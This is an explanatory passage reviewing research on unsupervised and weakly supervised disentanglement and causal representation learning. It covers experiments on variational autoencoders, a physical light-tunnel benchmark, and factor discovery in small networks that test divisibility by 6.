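Locatello and colleagues trained *variational autoencoders* on images with known causes to test how well existing methods work in practice. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (ten in this study) and adds some noise, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the noisy numbers. Training balances the accuracy of the rebuilt image against a penalty that pushes the numbers towards independent Gaussians. A rotation of independent Gaussians cannot be detected, so if these networks separate causes, some other part of their design must be responsible.

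The researchers compared six versions of the penalty at six strengths, each from 50 random starting points, on seven data sets. Four data sets contained simple rendered shapes or pictures of objects. The other three were versions of one of these four with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* added. The researchers used the known causes only to score the results.

The type of penalty explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and the type and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random starting point. A run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one if its starting point was luckier. Sparse autoencoders also depend on their starting points.

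The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, which makes this variation matter more. Reconstruction error and similar scores did not consistently indicate which models had separated the causes. The researchers also chose the best setting on one data set and compared it with a randomly selected model on another. The chosen setting did at least as well in 59% of trials, against the roughly 50% expected by chance. The figure was 55% when the measure of separation also changed, and 81% when the data set and measure stayed the same and only the starting point differed.

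The penalties made the encoder's noisy outputs nearly uncorrelated, as intended. But people normally use the average of these outputs as the representation, and the averages were generally more correlated at higher penalty strengths.

Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. Better values would not solve the problem of choosing a run without labels. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. They also found that measures of separation sometimes disagree, partly because the measures define separation differently.

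### Pairs of inputs that differ in a few causes

Interventions provide information that observation doesn't. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. Gene A influences the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Switching off gene A therefore weakens the trait, but switching off gene B has no effect on it.

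Changing one cause at a time also solves the problem of the rotated Gaussians. Changing only a moves the activation along u, and changing only b moves it along v. A plot of many of the resulting differences in activation shows two lines, which give the directions of the true causes. In a rotated description, both causes would have to change every time.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that a version of this idea works even with nonlinear mixing. Their theorem has these conditions:

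- The causes are independent and continuous, and all have the same distribution.
- The observation is a smooth function of the causes with a smooth inverse, so different causes always give different observations. There is no noise except what the causes themselves include.
- The observations come in pairs. Within each pair, exactly k causes get new values and the others stay the same. The method knows k but not which causes changed.
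- For each cause, it is possible to draw two pairs whose sets of unchanged causes have only that cause in common.
- The number of pairs is unlimited.

Any model that satisfies these conditions and reproduces the distribution of the pairs has one variable per cause. The order of the variables and the scale on which each is measured are arbitrary.

Suppose, for example, that images vary only in colour, size and angle, and that the two images in each pair differ in just one of these. When only the angle changes, two of the model's variables must stay the same, so those two can depend only on colour and size. When only the size changes, two variables must again stay the same, and they can depend only on colour and angle. The variable that stays the same in both cases can therefore depend only on colour. The same argument applies to size and angle.

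The fourth condition requires at least (d − 1)/2 of the d causes to change in each pair, because if k causes change, any two sets of unchanged causes share at least d − 2k members. With five causes, at least two must change. Comparing more than two sets at a time should extend the argument to pairs that differ in fewer causes.

In practice nobody knows k, so Locatello and colleagues estimated it during training. For each pair of images, their method measures how much each variable of the autoencoder changes. It treats variables that change by less than the midpoint between the smallest and largest changes as shared, and gives them the same value for both images. In a study of over 15,000 models on five data sets, including photographs of a robot arm, they report that such pairs were enough to learn separate causes reliably.

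The contrast pairs used to search for truth in language models don't satisfy the conditions, because whether a text is true and whether it agrees with Alice both change in every pair. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) shows that some common types of partial labelling also don't guarantee that the causes will be separated, and provides rules for determining whether a combination of types does.

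### Five causes in a light tunnel

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data they generate according to the method's own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical device instead. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light sits at one end of a closed tunnel. The light passes through two polarising filters, each on a rotating frame, before it reaches a camera. Sensors measure the lamp's electric current, the angles of the filters and the light at several points.

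The five known causes are the three brightness levels and the two filter angles, θ₁ and θ₂. Their effects are simple. Pixel values are roughly proportional to the lamp's brightness, except where the picture is overexposed, and the filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small constant for light that gets through even crossed filters. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo in the image that shows each angle separately.

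Gamella and colleagues checked that the images contain enough information to recover the causes by training a small network on 5,000 labeled images and testing it on 500 others. Its R² was 0.976 on the data set used for the first two methods below and 0.914 on the data set used for the third, so missing information can't explain a method's failure.

They also built a simulator that produces noise-free images and sensor readings from the same five inputs. If a method works on the simulated data but not on the real data, the cause is probably something the simulator leaves out, such as lamp flicker or camera noise.

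**Contrastive causal representation learning** uses data from interventions on single causes. According to a theorem by Buchholz and colleagues (2023), the method should recover both the causes and the graph of influences among them if the data include at least one intervention on each cause. The theorem assumes that the causes influence one another linearly with Gaussian noise, and that the observations are a nonlinear, noise-free function of the causes. Gamella and colleagues collected 10,000 images without an intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one cause.

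On the simulated images, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.89. On the real images it was 0.29, and the recovered graph differed widely between runs. Any rotation of five independent causes with equal variance would score at least 1/√5, or 0.45. The causes in the experiment were correlated, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the method lost information rather than just mixing the causes. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. They suggest that it makes it difficult for the method to detect small shifts in its own variables, as it has to do. In preliminary trials, the method also failed if the noise in the causes had a nonzero average.

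**Multiview learning** needs two kinds of measurement, or views, that depend on some of the same causes. It trains one encoder per view so that their outputs agree, which should preserve the shared causes and discard the rest. Its theorem guarantees only that the shared causes are recovered as a group, not that they are separated. The method consistently recovered the three colours from the images combined with readings from the current and light sensors, even though those readings violated one of its assumptions.

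The method failed to recover either angle from the images combined with an angle sensor, even though the sensor reads the angle almost directly. The sensor encoders worked correctly, but the image encoder missed the angles. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 on the angles when trained with labels, so it was capable of finding them. Results on simulated data were about as poor, so noise can't be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues guess that the colours are easier to recover because a digital image already has separate red, green and blue channels.

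**CITRIS**, the third method, learns from a sequence in which the causes change over time, with a label at each step for the cause, if any, that the experimenter intervened on. It assigns a group of its variables to each cause. These groups predicted their assigned causes with an average R² of only 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues tried several changes to the design and training, but none helped, and they could not find the reason for the poor results.

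The researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the real system violates an assumption of the theorem. Noise seems to cause this for the contrastive method. In the second, the assumptions may hold, but training doesn't reach the solution the theorem describes. Theorems of this kind usually assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The researchers searched many settings, and the developers of two of the three methods helped them run the code, but they can't rule out that the multiview method and CITRIS would have worked with a different network or more data.

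The researchers tested one method from each of three families, preferring those with usable code. A computer chose the inputs, which made the influences among the causes artificial, so the experiment mainly tests assumptions about how causes produce observations. They stress that only a failure is informative, since a method that succeeds in the tunnel could still fail elsewhere.

The contrastive method's weakness may matter less for neural networks, because their activations normally have no measurement noise. But properties of the input that the experimenter doesn't control could have an effect similar to noise, and the other two methods failed even without noise.

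### A network that decides divisibility by 6

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, applied ideas from this field to a neural network. Their method looks for a few hidden *factors* that summarise how units in earlier layers influence units in later ones. Each factor is computed from some units and affects others.

The key assumption is that each factor has *anchors*: at least one unit that influences only this factor, and at least one that only this factor influences. Suppose units 1 and 3 feed into factor P, which affects units 4 and 5, while units 2 and 3 feed into factor Q, which affects units 5 and 6. The influences between units are then:

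| Unit | Units it affects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

Units 1 and 2 are anchors, and their rows show exactly what each factor affects. Unit 3's row contains both other rows. Someone with only the table can therefore find the factors by looking for rows that don't contain a smaller row. Without anchors, several sets of factors could produce the same table.

Saulus and colleagues prove that, with anchors, the factors' connections are unique up to the order of the factors. Finding the table requires further assumptions, including that the recorded units have no hidden common causes and that each factor depends on at least two units. The values of a factor are determined only up to a one-to-one relabelling, or up to scale and offset if each factor is a weighted sum of units. The method must also be given the number of factors.

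On artificial systems that satisfied the assumptions, the MCC averaged 0.83 when at least one of the two steps, from units to factors or from factors to units, was linear. In the six settings with a reported comparison, the MCC ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, whereas randomly rotating the true or learned factors gave 0.58 to 0.70. Random rotation is a good null control because rotated factors contain the same information and differ only in how they divide it.

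For the test on real networks, they trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is even and whether the sum of its digits is divisible by 3. They applied their method to all 96 hidden units of each network, set the number of factors to three, and compared the factors with divisibility by 2, 3 and 6. They also included the sum of the digits as an alternative to divisibility by 3, and used divisibility by unrelated primes, such as 5, 7 and 11, as a negative control.

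The average MCC was 0.41 for the expected concepts and 0.03 for the controls. A version of the score that also detects curved relations gave 0.72 and 0.07. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On the second measure, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3.

The result for even numbers is the most convincing. Being even correlates at only 0.45 with being divisible by 6, so a factor that only tracked the network's output could not have reached a correlation of 0.80. The evidence for divisibility by 3 is much weaker, because divisibility by 3 correlates at 0.63 with the output. A factor that correlates at 0.55 with the output and is otherwise unrelated to the number would correlate at about 0.35 with divisibility by 3, slightly more than the researchers found.

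The negative controls can't detect this problem, since divisibility by 5, 7 or 11 is unrelated to the correct output. Divisibility by 12 would be a harder test, because it correlates at 0.67 with divisibility by 6 but the network doesn't need to compute it.

The average of 0.72 is too high to come from the three divisibility concepts alone, so the sum of the digits must have matched a factor fairly well. The networks may add up the digits as a person would, but the sum is such a simple function of the input that an untrained network might preserve it too. Saulus and colleagues note that a poor match is also hard to interpret, because a network may have learned a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. They leave it to future work to intervene on the factors and see whether the network's answers change as expected.
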